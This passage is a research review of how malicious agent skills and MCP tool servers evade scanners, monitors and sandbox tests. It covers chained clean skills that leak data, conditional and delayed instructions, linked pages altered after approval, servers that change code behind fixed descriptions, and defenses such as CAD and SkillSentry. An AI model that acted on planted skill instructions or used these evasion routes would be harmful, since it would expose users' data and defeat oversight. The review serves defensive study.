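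Ahad and colleagues then had another model, Mistral-7B, read each plan as a whole. This "compositional intent verifier" must cite the policy clause that a plan violates before calling the plan unsafe. The verifier, combined with four fixed rules that follow data through the plan, caught all 10 confirmed attacks and flagged none of the eight benign plans.

The sample is very small, so finding no false alarms among eight plans is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of about 30%. The perfect recall is also partly circular, because a case counted as confirmed only if the verifier had called it unsafe, so the verifier could not miss one. The verifier was uncertain about the other four plans, but a small Llama model that scored every plan against a policy rubric had rated all 14 as violations. If all 14 were real violations, the verifier's recall would be 10 of 14, or 71%.

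The data-flow rules provide better evidence because they played no part in confirming the cases. They flagged nine of the 10 confirmed attacks, three of the four uncertain plans and none of the benign ones. When Ahad and colleagues applied the rules to single tasks, they found nothing, as expected for a violation that exists only in the combination of tasks. However, the four rules closely match the four kinds of attack in the study, so they might do worse on an unanticipated kind.

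It is harder to say how much of the classifiers' failure came from seeing one task at a time. They look for things like toxic language and jailbreaks, and unlike the verifier, they did not have the company's policy. Ahad and colleagues also had the Llama model score single tasks against its policy rubric. In 12 of the 14 plans, at least one task alone scored 4 out of 5, which was high enough to count as a violation when the model scored a whole plan. The model was not a reliable reviewer, since it also wrongly flagged 5 of 14 requests rewritten to comply with policy, but its scores suggest that many of the tasks looked suspicious on their own to a reviewer that had the policy.

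Ahad and colleagues prove that, if every task is safe in isolation, no improved classifier could close the gap by checking tasks separately. The two-part and four-part examples above make a similar assumption, that every part looks benign. However, the Llama scores cast doubt on whether the tasks are safe in isolation for most of these plans. A cleaner test would have one model judge the tasks separately and then together, using the same policy and the same false-positive rate.

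### Skills that become dangerous together

A marketplace can correctly approve every skill by its own standards and still leave users exposed to attacks that chain skills from different packages. One skill may read email and another may send it. Neither contains a malicious instruction, but an agent with both could obey a planted message and forward private data to a stranger.

In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for such combinations among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. Their system, KnotScryer, records what each skill takes in, produces and can affect. It links two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and pass it to the second. It then looks for paths from private or untrusted data to a risky action, and an LLM checks whether a plausible task would connect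 the steps.

KnotScryer found 612 risky chains of skills. An average of 79.2% of them worked in tests with three agent programs and three models. Cisco's scanner, which checked one skill at a time, had passed every skill in 84 of the chains (13.7%) and flagged at least one skill in another 522. Its labels were incomplete for the remaining six.

Li and colleagues point out that a flag on one skill doesn't reveal the chain, but a user who heeded the flag and left the skill out would still have avoided the chain. The more serious problem is that the scanner also flags many harmless skills, and the study doesn't report how often the scanner flags at least one skill in an ordinary combination of the same size. Without that rate, we can't count the 522 flagged chains as successes for reviewing skills separately.

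*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule on every pair of skills in a set. Its tool, SkillReact, uses text patterns to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and forbids ten combinations of capabilities. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. The rule flagged 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills, or 22.25%.

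Most of these alarms were false. A person checked 200 of them, 20 for each forbidden combination, with help from two LLMs. When the results are weighted by how common each combination is, 18.2% of the alarms described a real risk (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

The published counts also show how well the two LLMs judged the pairs. Each LLM read both skills' instructions and the text that had triggered the rule. The human reviewer considered 39 of the 200 alarms valid.

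| LLM | Valid alarms recognised | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 39 (49%) | 2 of 161 (1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 39 (92%) | 16 of 161 (10%) |

An LLM that reads two skills together can therefore remove most of a crude rule's false alarms, although one of these models also dismissed half of the real risks. The human saw both models' answers before deciding and never overruled them when they agreed, so the table may overstate how accurate both models are.

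Even a valid alarm about a pair of skills identifies only a capability that an attack could use. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same explicit request to download and run a program, and changed only which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a flagged pair and in 17 of 18 with no skills. The request and the model mattered more than the pair. Many agents can already read files and reach the network without any skills, so a pair that supplies those two abilities adds little to them.

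Joint auditing does not reliably catch attacks deliberately spread over several skills. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *COREDSKILL*, found that it raised detection to 28.7%, from between 3.3% and 11.3%, but also raised false alarms on clean sets from zero to 24%.

### The cost of reading everything together

Reviewing skills jointly makes the input longer. In Etteib and colleagues' marketplace scan, reading a skill in full took an average of 1,878 tokens, so 20 installed skills would take about 38,000. Current models easily accept that much text, and the price is modest. Kim and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 cost 2.8 cents per skill and their trained model 0.4 cents. At those rates, reading 20 skills once would cost about 55 cents with GPT-5.4 or 8 cents with the trained model.

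Reviewing 20 skills together may be a bigger problem for accuracy than for the budget. Etteib and colleagues' judge caught fewer disguised attacks when it read whole skills than when it read selected passages, and 20 skills contain far more harmless text than one. Selecting passages would shorten the input, but it could also drop steps of an attack or separate them.

The number of combinations is a much bigger obstacle for a marketplace. A collection of n skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

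| Skills | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one user's agent) | 190 | 1,140 |
| 1,062 (popular skills in the KnotScryer study) | 563,391 | 199 million |
| 13,598 (all skills in that study) | 92 million | 419 billion |

Reading every pair in the full collection once would cost about $5 million at GPT-5.4's price per skill, and each new skill would add thousands of pairs. A marketplace therefore needs a cheap filter to choose which combinations an LLM reads.

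KnotScryer is a very strict filter of this kind. On the 1,062 popular skills, matching risk labels alone produced 829,462 possible links between skills, while KnotScryer kept 13 chains. It took 98 seconds, compared with about three for matching labels. All 13 chains worked with at least one agent program when the model was GLM-5.1.

The strictness probably greatly reduces recall. Li and colleagues also tested a random sample of 500 links from the label-matching method. With GLM-5.1, 40.8% worked in one agent program, 7.0% in another and 1.6% in the third. Even the lowest rate would mean about 13,000 working links among the 829,462. If the sample is representative, KnotScryer's filter discards nearly all the combinations that an attacker could use, so the LLM never reads them.

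Wang and colleagues recommend checking the skills that a user actually installs together. A reviewer can then read 20 skills as one document instead of checking 190 pairs. A check by simple rules is faster, taking less than a millisecond per installation in their tool, but it produces many alarms. If a user's 20 skills resembled the 651 in the study, the rules would flag about 42 of the 190 pairs, and perhaps eight of those would involve a real risk.

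A verdict on a set of installed skills also goes out of date whenever the user adds or updates a skill. If a user installs 20 skills one at a time, rereading the whole set after each installation requires 210 skill readings, compared with 20 if each skill is read only once.

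## What can no review of the text catch?

A reviewer may miss an attack because it misjudges text that contains the whole attack, or because the text lacks the fact that makes a skill malicious. A better model or prompt can fix only the first problem. The text usually contains everything a reviewer needs to detect conditional instructions and chains contained in one package. Other attacks depend on something outside the text, such as a web page that will change next month.

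### Misjudging an attack that is in the text

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, then traced each miss through the scanner's reports and logs. In each of the four scanners that used an LLM, most misses (64.3% to 90.4%) were misjudgements in which the scanner identified the payload but rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it. One scanner, for example, detected instructions to bias company valuations but treated them as a compliance issue.

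The researchers then improved the prompt of one scanner, skill-vetter, and tested it on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills they had not used before. With GPT-5.4, the average number of missed attacks fell from 10.7 to 6.3, and false alarms fell from 66.3 to 8.7. Both prompts were tested on the same skills, so the skills already contained the information needed for the extra correct verdicts.

### When the text is the same either way

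Suppose two authors submit note-taking skills with exactly the same text, which tells the agent to follow a setup guide on a linked web page. One author will leave the page unchanged, while the other will later add an instruction to copy the user's notes to an outside address.

When the same text is malicious in some cases and benign in others, no reviewer that sees only the text can tell the cases apart, however capable it is. Its recall on that text therefore equals its false-positive rate. A reviewer that flags the text 30% of the time catches 30% of the malicious copies and wrongly flags 30% of the benign ones. For a stricter reviewer that flags it 90% of the time, both rates are 90%.

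The general rule also covers texts that differ only somewhat. Let P₁ be the distribution of reviewed texts among malicious items and P₀ the distribution among benign ones. Then:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to any one set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. A reviewer's recall is the probability under P₁ of the set of texts the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the probability of that same set under P₀. Recall minus the false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed TV.

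Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, apply this bound to monitors that read one fragment of an agent's work at a time. They conclude that overcoming it requires changing what the monitor observes, since a stronger classifier would face the same limit. The bound does not require an attacker, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to agents that fail by accident. That paper also notes that the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records.

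Only some of the attacks in real collections are visible in the text. If 40% of malicious skills are indistinguishable from benign ones, a reviewer that flags 5% of benign skills can reach a recall of at most 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 62%, even if it catches all the other malicious skills and however much the model improves.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured both problems in one experiment. An assistant gives a customer a value presented as coming from their own personal record, and a monitor must decide whether it came from another customer's record. Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign items passed, so guessing scores 50%.

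When both values were picked at random from the same list, nothing in the text could reveal a leak, and nine LLMs scored about 50%. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the LLMs averaged 60.9%. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same advice did not help when the texts were indistinguishable (50.3% before, 49.2% after).

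The nine models, which range from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Newer ones may well notice the wrong type without help, but they could not do better than chance on the indistinguishable texts. Reasoning about the missing fact does not help either. When Xu asked models to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different, they scored 50.4%. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the two runs, they scored 90.0%.

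### Linked content that changes after review

A skill may send the agent to a web page for instructions. The page can be harmless at the time of review, so even a reviewer that opens the link finds nothing wrong. The author can rewrite the page later without changing the skill.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless fake skill. After every scanner it tried had passed the skill, AIR changed the page the skill linked to. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that figure and that AIR was launching a skill marketplace.

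Attackers have used the same approach in real campaigns for months, according to The Hacker News. An organisation could stop these attacks by rejecting every skill that takes instructions from a page the skill's author can edit, but this would also reject every legitimate skill that links to its own documentation.

### A server that changes behind its description

Tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol have a similar weakness. The agent's model reads each tool's description but not the code behind it, so a server's operator can change what a tool does without changing its description.

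King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much a reader of descriptions misses. They built 82 malicious variants of 31 real third-party servers. In 52 of the variants, the list of tools and descriptions that the server sent to the agent was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

They then ran an agent with these servers in sealed containers, recording the descriptions, the agent's transcript and the system calls. Cisco's MCP scanner, a separate product from its Skill Scanner, read the descriptions with its YARA rules and no LLM. It caught 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect (15.9%) and flagged 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions. Its recall was thus about the same as its false-positive rate. (Some of the other sessions also used a malicious variant whose payload never took effect, so a few of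 those false alarms may have been correct warnings.)

Missing information explains only part of this result. The other 30 variants did change the tool list, and the scanner's rules missed many of them because the wording was unfamiliar. An LLM might have recognised those. But if each variant counts equally, even a reviewer that recognised every malicious description, with the same false-positive rate, could have caught at most 30/82 + 52/82 × 0.163, or about 47%. The exact limit depends on how many sessions used each variant.

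The missing evidence was in the system calls. King and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on summaries of these calls, which list how often programs made each type and which network addresses they contacted. It caught 602 of the 615 malicious sessions that the scanner had missed, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. Qwen3-80B had no such training but received 14 labelled examples along with the descriptions and transcript. It caught 460 of the 615, with a false-positive rate of 7.3%.

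The figure of 602 is probably higher than the model would achieve elsewhere, because it had trained on other sessions with the same kinds of attack. On attack families absent from its training, its AUC was 0.922. That fell to 0.759 when the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained the model. The model had evidently relied on those details, some of which may be specific to the test environment, although hiding them also removes real evidence about where data went.

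More information does not guarantee a good verdict either. Falco, a widely used program that applies fixed rules to system calls, flagged every session in the study, malicious or not. Its default rules flag actions such as starting a command shell, which suits an ordinary server but not an agent that routinely starts shells.

System-call records are also limited because they exist only once the tool has run, so in this study they reveal an attack after the session is over. Sandbox testing can produce such records before installation if the payload takes effect during the test. Some attacks, such as a tool that returns false content, leave no trace in the system calls or the transcript.

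When a server's code is available, a reviewer can compare it with the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Its checker uses one LLM prompt to test whether the code and description agree, another to test whether they conflict, and a third to settle any disagreement between the two answers. The checker found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools.

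Most of these tools lacked a function listed in their descriptions, and many mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as outdated documentation. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of malice. The comparison is also impossible when the operator runs the server on its own machines and does not publish the code.

### Files the reviewer never reads

A payload may be in a part of the package that the reviewer never receives. Cisco's Skill Scanner, for example, leaves out content that exceeds a size limit when it builds the prompt for its LLM. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reports 66 cases in which neither the scanner's rules nor its LLM reported the payload. In 39 of them, the LLM had never received the body of the skill's instructions. Counting those 39 as model errors would be misleading, since a better model would have received the same incomplete prompt.

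Scanners also draw the wrong conclusions from content they cannot read. About 6% of the findings behind false alarms in the study treated an incomplete inspection as a sign of malice. But in 92 of the 177 cases where Skill-vetter missed a malicious skill, it had detected the harmful instructions and dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out. Some of these skills told the user to run a script from elsewhere.

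The researchers recommend treating unread content as uncertainty. A scanner could report "not fully reviewed" as a separate verdict, so the user would know that a clean result covers only part of the package. This is the only one of the four gaps that a scanner's operator can close alone, by making sure the model reads every file.

### Actions that depend on who asks and why

A reviewer who has every file and knows exactly what the skill will do may still not know whether the user would want it. Schmotz and colleagues' backup example showed that one company's policy can allow an upload that another's forbids.

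The same problem causes many false alarms. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or local data, and nearly half of those involved ordinary dealings with a service. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued the key. This was a misjudgement, because a careful reviewer could have cleared the skill from its text. It would be harder to clear a skill that sends data to a server whose owner the text does not identify.

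Human reviewers face the same limit. The researchers checked 350 skills that earlier studies had collected from public marketplaces and labelled malicious. They confirmed 243 as malicious and reclassified 53 as benign. They excluded the other 54 because the author's intent was unclear or the skill could do harm despite its seemingly legitimate purpose. Removing such cases is reasonable when testing scanners, but the resulting scores are weak evidence of how scanners handle them.

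A marketplace has particular difficulty because it gives all its users the same verdict. Suppose a skill backs up notes to a certain server, and 30% of users are not allowed to send data there. Approving the skill is wrong for those users, and blocking it is wrong for the other 70%. A reviewer that works for one organisation can do better if it has that organisation's policy and the user's request.

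### Binding the reviewed version to the running one

One response is to make sure the agent runs exactly what the reviewer approved. Shen and colleagues' system, SIGIL, does this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if any character in the file changes.

After approval, SIGIL stores the skill or its fingerprint in a registry, together with the audit report and the permissions the skill may use. The registry exposes any later change to these records. When an agent needs the skill, a loader checks the copy against the registry before any of its text reaches the model. The loader also enforces the approved permissions. Both protections work only if the agent has no other way to load a skill.

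In tests based on 1,079 real skills, SIGIL scored 95.1% against changes that an author or registry makes after approval, and 100% against tampering with the user's installed copy. Loading a skill took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry.

Of the four gaps, binding closes the one caused by changing linked content, but only if the fingerprint covers that content. If a skill only links to a page, its fingerprint stays the same when the page changes. To cover the page, the skill's author would have to copy it into the package, or the registry would have to store a fingerprint of it too. Neither works for a page that is useful because it changes, such as a news feed.

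For servers, binding helps when the user installs the code locally and the reviewer has read it. A fingerprint of the description alone would have matched in all 52 of King and colleagues' unchanged cases. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the user has no reliable way to check which code is running.

Binding does not address the other two gaps. It can guarantee that an unread file has not changed since the review, but nobody knows what the file contains. It also does not establish whether a particular user would authorise an upload.

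Binding makes more work for honest authors, because every update needs a new review. The Hacker News likewise advises users to pin a skill to the exact version they vetted and to check it again whenever anything changes. A malicious update then has to go through review with its payload in the text, and whether it is caught depends on the reviewer's judgement.

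## What raises coverage, and at what cost?

A reviewer can catch more attacks by judging the text better or by getting evidence from outside it. The remedies described so far all had drawbacks: retraining made two classifiers flag harmless articles, joint review multiplied the amount of text to read, and a jury of models that cleared the false alarms also cleared three malicious skills. Other options are to ask the reviewer a narrower question, to show it what the user wanted, or to run the skill and record what happens. When the condition is in code, a solver can sometimes find the trigger.

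### A narrower question

In Sanko and Tian's study of instructions that loosen human oversight, the same model reached an F1 of 0.65 when asked specifically about oversight, against 0.36 for the best scanner configuration. Narrowing the question requires almost no extra resources, but the model then finds only the harm named in the question, which someone has to think of first. Covering many harms this way also accumulates false alarms from each question. If ten questions each wrongly flagged 2% of benign skills and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 18% of them.

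### Judging each sentence against the user's request

Many filters classify a passage without using the user's request. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces CAD, a filter that uses both the request and the rest of the document. CAD checks the text that tools return to an agent and deletes every sentence it classifies as malicious.

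CAD relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. Let φ(t) be the embedding of a text t, q the user's request, s the document, and s₋ⱼ the document without its sentence sⱼ. CAD describes the sentence by two lists joined end to end:

xⱼ = [φ(sⱼ), φ(q + s) − φ(q + s₋ⱼ)]

Here q + s means the request followed by the document. The first list represents the sentence by itself, and the second represents what it adds to everything around it. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a sentence about breakfast should add little, while a sentence about transferring money should add something that doesn't fit. A small neural network turns xⱼ into a probability, and CAD deletes the sentence if the probability exceeds 0.5.

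Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed its tasks, not recall. Some attacks had fixed wording, while in adaptive attacks another model rewrote the injection over six rounds, using the defended agent's responses as feedback. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the CAD defense cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 59.6% to zero and of adaptive attacks from 52.5% to 8.0%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks with CAD and 65.8% without it.

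The rates vary widely between kinds of task, which these averages don't show. The table covers three task areas from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complex tasks. Each cell gives the rate without CAD, then with it.

| Task area | Adaptive attacks that succeed, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive attacks that succeed, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed without an attack, Qwen3-235B |
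|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 67.4% → 5.6% | 81.9% → 6.9% | 81.2% → 50.0% |
| Slack | 55.2% → 14.3% | 75.2% → 34.3% | 85.7% → 81.0% |
| Travel | 35.0% → 4.3% | 55.0% → 7.1% | 80.0% → 55.0% |
| GitHub | 12.8% → 8.3% | 16.1% → 16.1% | 65.0% → 50.0% |
| Shopping | 19.4% → 3.3% | 32.8% → 5.6% | 50.0% → 5.0% |
| Daily life | 73.0% → 14.0% | 89.0% → 48.5% | 80.0% → 40.0% |

With CAD in place, attack success ranged from 3.3% to 14.3% for one agent and from 5.6% to 48.5% for the other. Qwen3-235B's lowest rate, on shopping, is not much of an achievement, because the agent completed only 5% of its tasks there, down from 50%. Each area has only about 20 tasks, so the completion rates are rough. The GitHub results are hard to interpret because the attacking model was evidently bad at those tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen agent 66.7% of the time there, far more often than the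 adaptive ones.

Context mattered mainly in the more complex tasks. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks when using CAD. This rate fell to 28.3% when Liu and colleagues removed the user's request from the calculation, and to 16.7% when they removed the surrounding sentences instead. On AgentDojo, removing either one made little difference.

Liu and colleagues also trained CAD on paraphrased attacks. On AgentDojo, one setting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 8.0% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn, the agent completed only 3.3% of its tasks with the same setting. An operator therefore has to tune this training for each kind of work. CAD adds little running time, at most about 5% on average.

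A more basic problem with using CAD on skills is that a marketplace reviews a skill before any user has made a request, so CAD would lack half of the context. CAD also deletes whole sentences, so it can't remove an instruction from a useful sentence without deleting the useful part too. The published results don't separate conditional attacks from immediate ones.

### Running the skill in an environment built to provoke it

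Reading a skill can reveal a suspicious instruction, and running it can show what the instruction does. But an ordinary test run often shows nothing, because the test environment lacks the file, password or service that the attack needs. *SkillSentry* describes a system that supplies what is missing. It works in five steps:

1. An LLM works out from the skill's description which resources and actions the advertised task requires.
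2. It searches the instructions and scripts for behaviour that may go further, and writes a test plan for each case. The plan names the possible trigger, the expected action and the evidence that would show the action had taken place. A separate check discards plans that the skill's contents do not support.
3. The system sets up two simulated environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs. The other, which the paper calls a honey world, also contains a marked decoy, such as a fake credential.
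4. An agent does the same task four times, with and without the skill in each environment.
5. A verifier looks for completed actions that occur only with the skill and that the advertised task does not require.

Suppose the conditional version of the note-taking skill copies a note only if it mentions a contract. SkillSentry would add a fake contract note to the second environment. If a copy leaves the machine only when both the skill and the fake note are present, the skill caused the copying and the note triggered it. The runs without the skill rule out that the agent would have sent the note anyway.

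Running a skill can reveal behavior that a reviewer misses by reading it. The text of one tested skill stated that it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, an LLM reviewer, relied on that statement and rated the skill normal. SkillSentry placed decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The skill deleted the decoys anyway, whereas they stayed in place in a run with the skill off.

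One test used four sets of attacks, each rewritten to look different while doing the same harm. SkillSentry's average F1 was 92.95%, compared with 80.07% for the strongest baselines, and its false-positive rate was 8.18%, compared with 31.73%. The baseline figures use whichever scanner had the best F1 on each set, so they don't describe any single product. Cisco's scanner with its LLM had the best F1 on three of the sets, so its own average is a more practical comparison.

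| Averages over the four sets | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 92.95% | 8.18% |
| Best scanner on each set | 80.07% | 31.73% |
| Cisco with LLM on every set | 71.19% | 18.73% |

On the fourth set, the best scanner was SkillSpector's static mode, which flagged 80% of the benign skills. This result contributes 20 of the 31.73 points. SkillSentry's advantage in false positives is therefore smaller than the headline figure suggests, while its advantage in F1 over any single scanner is larger.

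Running the skill did not always help in the main experiment, which used standard benchmarks without these rewrites. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter, run by the agent program OpenClaw, reached an F1 of 97.44%, slightly above SkillSentry's 96.43%. On SkillTrustBench, both caught more than 96% of the harmful skills, but Skill Vetter flagged 49.5% of the benign ones, compared with 4.2% for SkillSentry. Skill Vetter caught at most 22% of any set of rewritten attacks.

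The system depends heavily on reading the skill first, as a test of its parts shows.

| Version | Recall on SkillTrustBench | Recall on MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Reading only | 80% | 84% |
| Running only | 8% | 4% |
| Full system without decoys | 80% | 84% |

Running skills without using their contents to guide the tests found almost nothing, because ordinary tasks rarely met the hidden conditions. The last three rows probably rest on a few dozen skills each, since their numbers are so round, but the difference between 4% and 95% is too large to be chance. The system does have a blind spot, because it never writes a test plan for an instruction that the first reading overlooks.

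SkillSentry labels each skill "unsafe", "no verified violation" or "unresolved". It uses "unresolved" when a test doesn't reach the behaviour it was meant to check, so that such a test doesn't count as a clean result. Someone still has to decide what to do with the unresolved skills.

The main drawback of higher coverage is greater token use. On a sample of 200 skills, SkillSentry took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill. Cisco's scanner with its LLM used about 9,000 tokens per skill, and Skill Vetter about 3,000.

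### Why a waiting instruction can stay dormant in a test

A test run reveals a conditional instruction only if the tester meets its condition and the agent then follows the instruction. The condition may be a particular date, type of request or file. If the instruction waits for a later session, the tester also has to preserve the agent's memory and continue the test until that session.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that obedience was the biggest problem. The paper's system, SkillDetonate, gives a skill to an agent in a sandbox and records the agent's system calls. When the agent opens a private file, it receives a marked placeholder instead of the contents. SkillDetonate tracks any data derived from the placeholder through later files and programs, and raises an alarm if that data reaches an unapproved network address. Without this tracking, SkillDetonate detected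 about as many attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

SkillDetonate caught 98% of the malicious skills in a benchmark of planted attacks and 87.6% of 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces. Ji and colleagues started with 703 marketplace skills but excluded 81 whose payloads they could not reproduce in the sandbox. Counting those 81 as misses would lower the marketplace rate to about 78%.

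In most of the misses among the 622, the agent read the malicious instruction and did not carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. Other payloads needed a live server, an access key or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. Cautious agents, which users want, are therefore poorly suited to this kind of test.

Guessing a trigger soon becomes impractical. Suppose the note-taking skill copies notes on only one day of the year, and only during one of 20 kinds of task. A tester who knows neither detail has 365 × 20 = 7,300 combinations to try, and 100 random runs would have a 1.4% chance of including the right one. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so trying every combination would take almost 13 days.

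An instruction written for an agent has to state its trigger in words the agent can follow, so a reader doesn't have to guess the trigger. This is why tests guided by the text did so much better in *SkillSentry*.

Benchmarks can overstate how well runtime testing detects malicious instructions that wait before acting. The procedure used to build MalSkillBench favoured attacks that act at once, so SkillSentry's 94.7% recall on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks that wait.

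*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) reports that conventional malware often checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. Ji and colleagues expect malicious skills to do the same, and they suggest using more realistic test environments and repeating runs with varied requests. Each extra run adds to the cost, and no number of runs can guarantee that every hidden behaviour has appeared.

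### What each kind of evidence added in a hybrid system

Truong-Le and colleagues combined all three approaches. Their system collects signature findings, runs the skill in a sandbox, and gives the results to a group of LLM agents that also read the skill and reach a verdict. To see what each source contributed, they gave the same agents different evidence about the same 140 skills.

| Evidence given to the LLM agents | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
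|---|---|---|---|
| Skill contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and signature findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence helped most, adding nine detections and removing 16 false alarms. Signature findings alone removed even more false alarms but lost 26 detections, possibly because the agents took a lack of serious findings as a sign of safety. Adding signature findings to the sandbox evidence helped catch five more malicious skills without adding any false alarms.

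The sandbox evidence, however, includes refusals as well as observed behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 ran each skill once, for up to five minutes, with instructions to try only the safe parts. It skipped any dangerous step and recorded the command and its reason for refusing. The system scores such a refusal almost as highly as an observed attack if it can trace the command to the skill's files.

The score starts from a base of 40, 70 or 100 points for each suspicious pattern, depending on severity. The system multiplies the base by a factor for the quality of the evidence, from 0.45 for an unsupported remark to 1.15 for an action that several records confirm. It then combines the results:

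score = min(100, highest + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

Evidence from independent sources adds a bonus of at most 15 points. A score of 35 or more counts as malicious. An instruction of medium severity that the system finds in the skill's text but does not detect at runtime gets 70 × 0.70 = 49 points, which is enough without the bonus. A clearly dangerous command that the agent refused to run gets at least 85.

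This scoring is useful against conditional instructions because the sandbox agent can report one without meeting its condition. But it also makes the table harder to interpret, because part of the improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 may come from Claude Opus 4.8 reading the skills rather than running them. Claude is probably a much better reader than Qwen3.5 122B, which gave the final verdicts. Giving Claude's written opinion of each skill to Qwen, without a sandbox run, could settle this.

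More evidence can also produce contradictions. One of the five false alarms was a research tool with a standard installation command from its vendor. The report described the command as harmless in one finding and as remote code execution in another. The sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, yet the final verdict was "malware" with a score of 92.

The final stage took a median of 109 seconds per skill on a cluster of eight A100 GPUs, not counting the sandbox run. It took 320 seconds when given only the skill's contents, so the extra evidence shortened this stage. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that one run may not trigger a delayed attack, and they did not test attacks designed to evade their system.

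### When a solver can find the trigger

If the condition is in code, a tester may be able to calculate the trigger. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, did this for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories and water plants. A logic bomb in a controller's program does nothing until a timer runs out or a sensor shows a certain value, then disrupts the machinery.

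Dantas and colleagues turn the program into a mathematical formula in which the sensor readings are unknowns, then use a solver to find readings that would break a safety rule. For example, a logic bomb might start an endless loop when an input equals 12. To catch this, they add a counter to every loop and a rule that the counter must stay below a limit. The solver finds that an input of 12 breaks the rule, which reveals the trigger. If no reading can break the rule, the method can often prove that for any length of operation.

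On a public collection of 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, the method found all 30 bombs and their triggers. It proved 29 of the harmless programs safe and could not decide about the last one. It also found the trigger in all five disguised versions of one bomb. Results on a larger collection modelled on a water treatment plant depended on the version.

| Trigger | Bombs found, archived version | Bombs found, later version |
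|---|---|---|
| Timer | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Particular input | 50 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Fault code | 49 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| All | 149 of 150 | 73 of 150 |

The later version has payloads with nonlinear arithmetic, in which a loop repeatedly squares a number i. After k rounds the result is i raised to the power 2ᵏ, so ten rounds give i¹⁰²⁴. The solver runs out of time because of this arithmetic, not because of the triggers.

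To reach 149, Dantas and colleagues had to let the solver assume arbitrary values for parts of the code that it could not translate. With a strict translation, which is the only kind that supports their proofs of safety, the method found 75 of the 150. Either way, it detects only endless loops and violations of rules that someone has written down.

Experts can also patch a program to remove the check and force the hidden behaviour to run, as *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes. In principle, both techniques apply to a script bundled with a skill.

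### Why ordinary language has no such solver

A solver needs an exact rule for when a condition is true, such as "the input equals 12." A condition like "the user is working on something confidential" has no such rule, because the agent's model evaluates it from the whole conversation, and the result might differ with another model or with the same model on another day. The only exact description of how the condition is evaluated is the model itself, which has billions of parameters and accepts any text as input, far more than a solver can handle. The harm is just as hard to define, since it may depend on what the user would have wanted.

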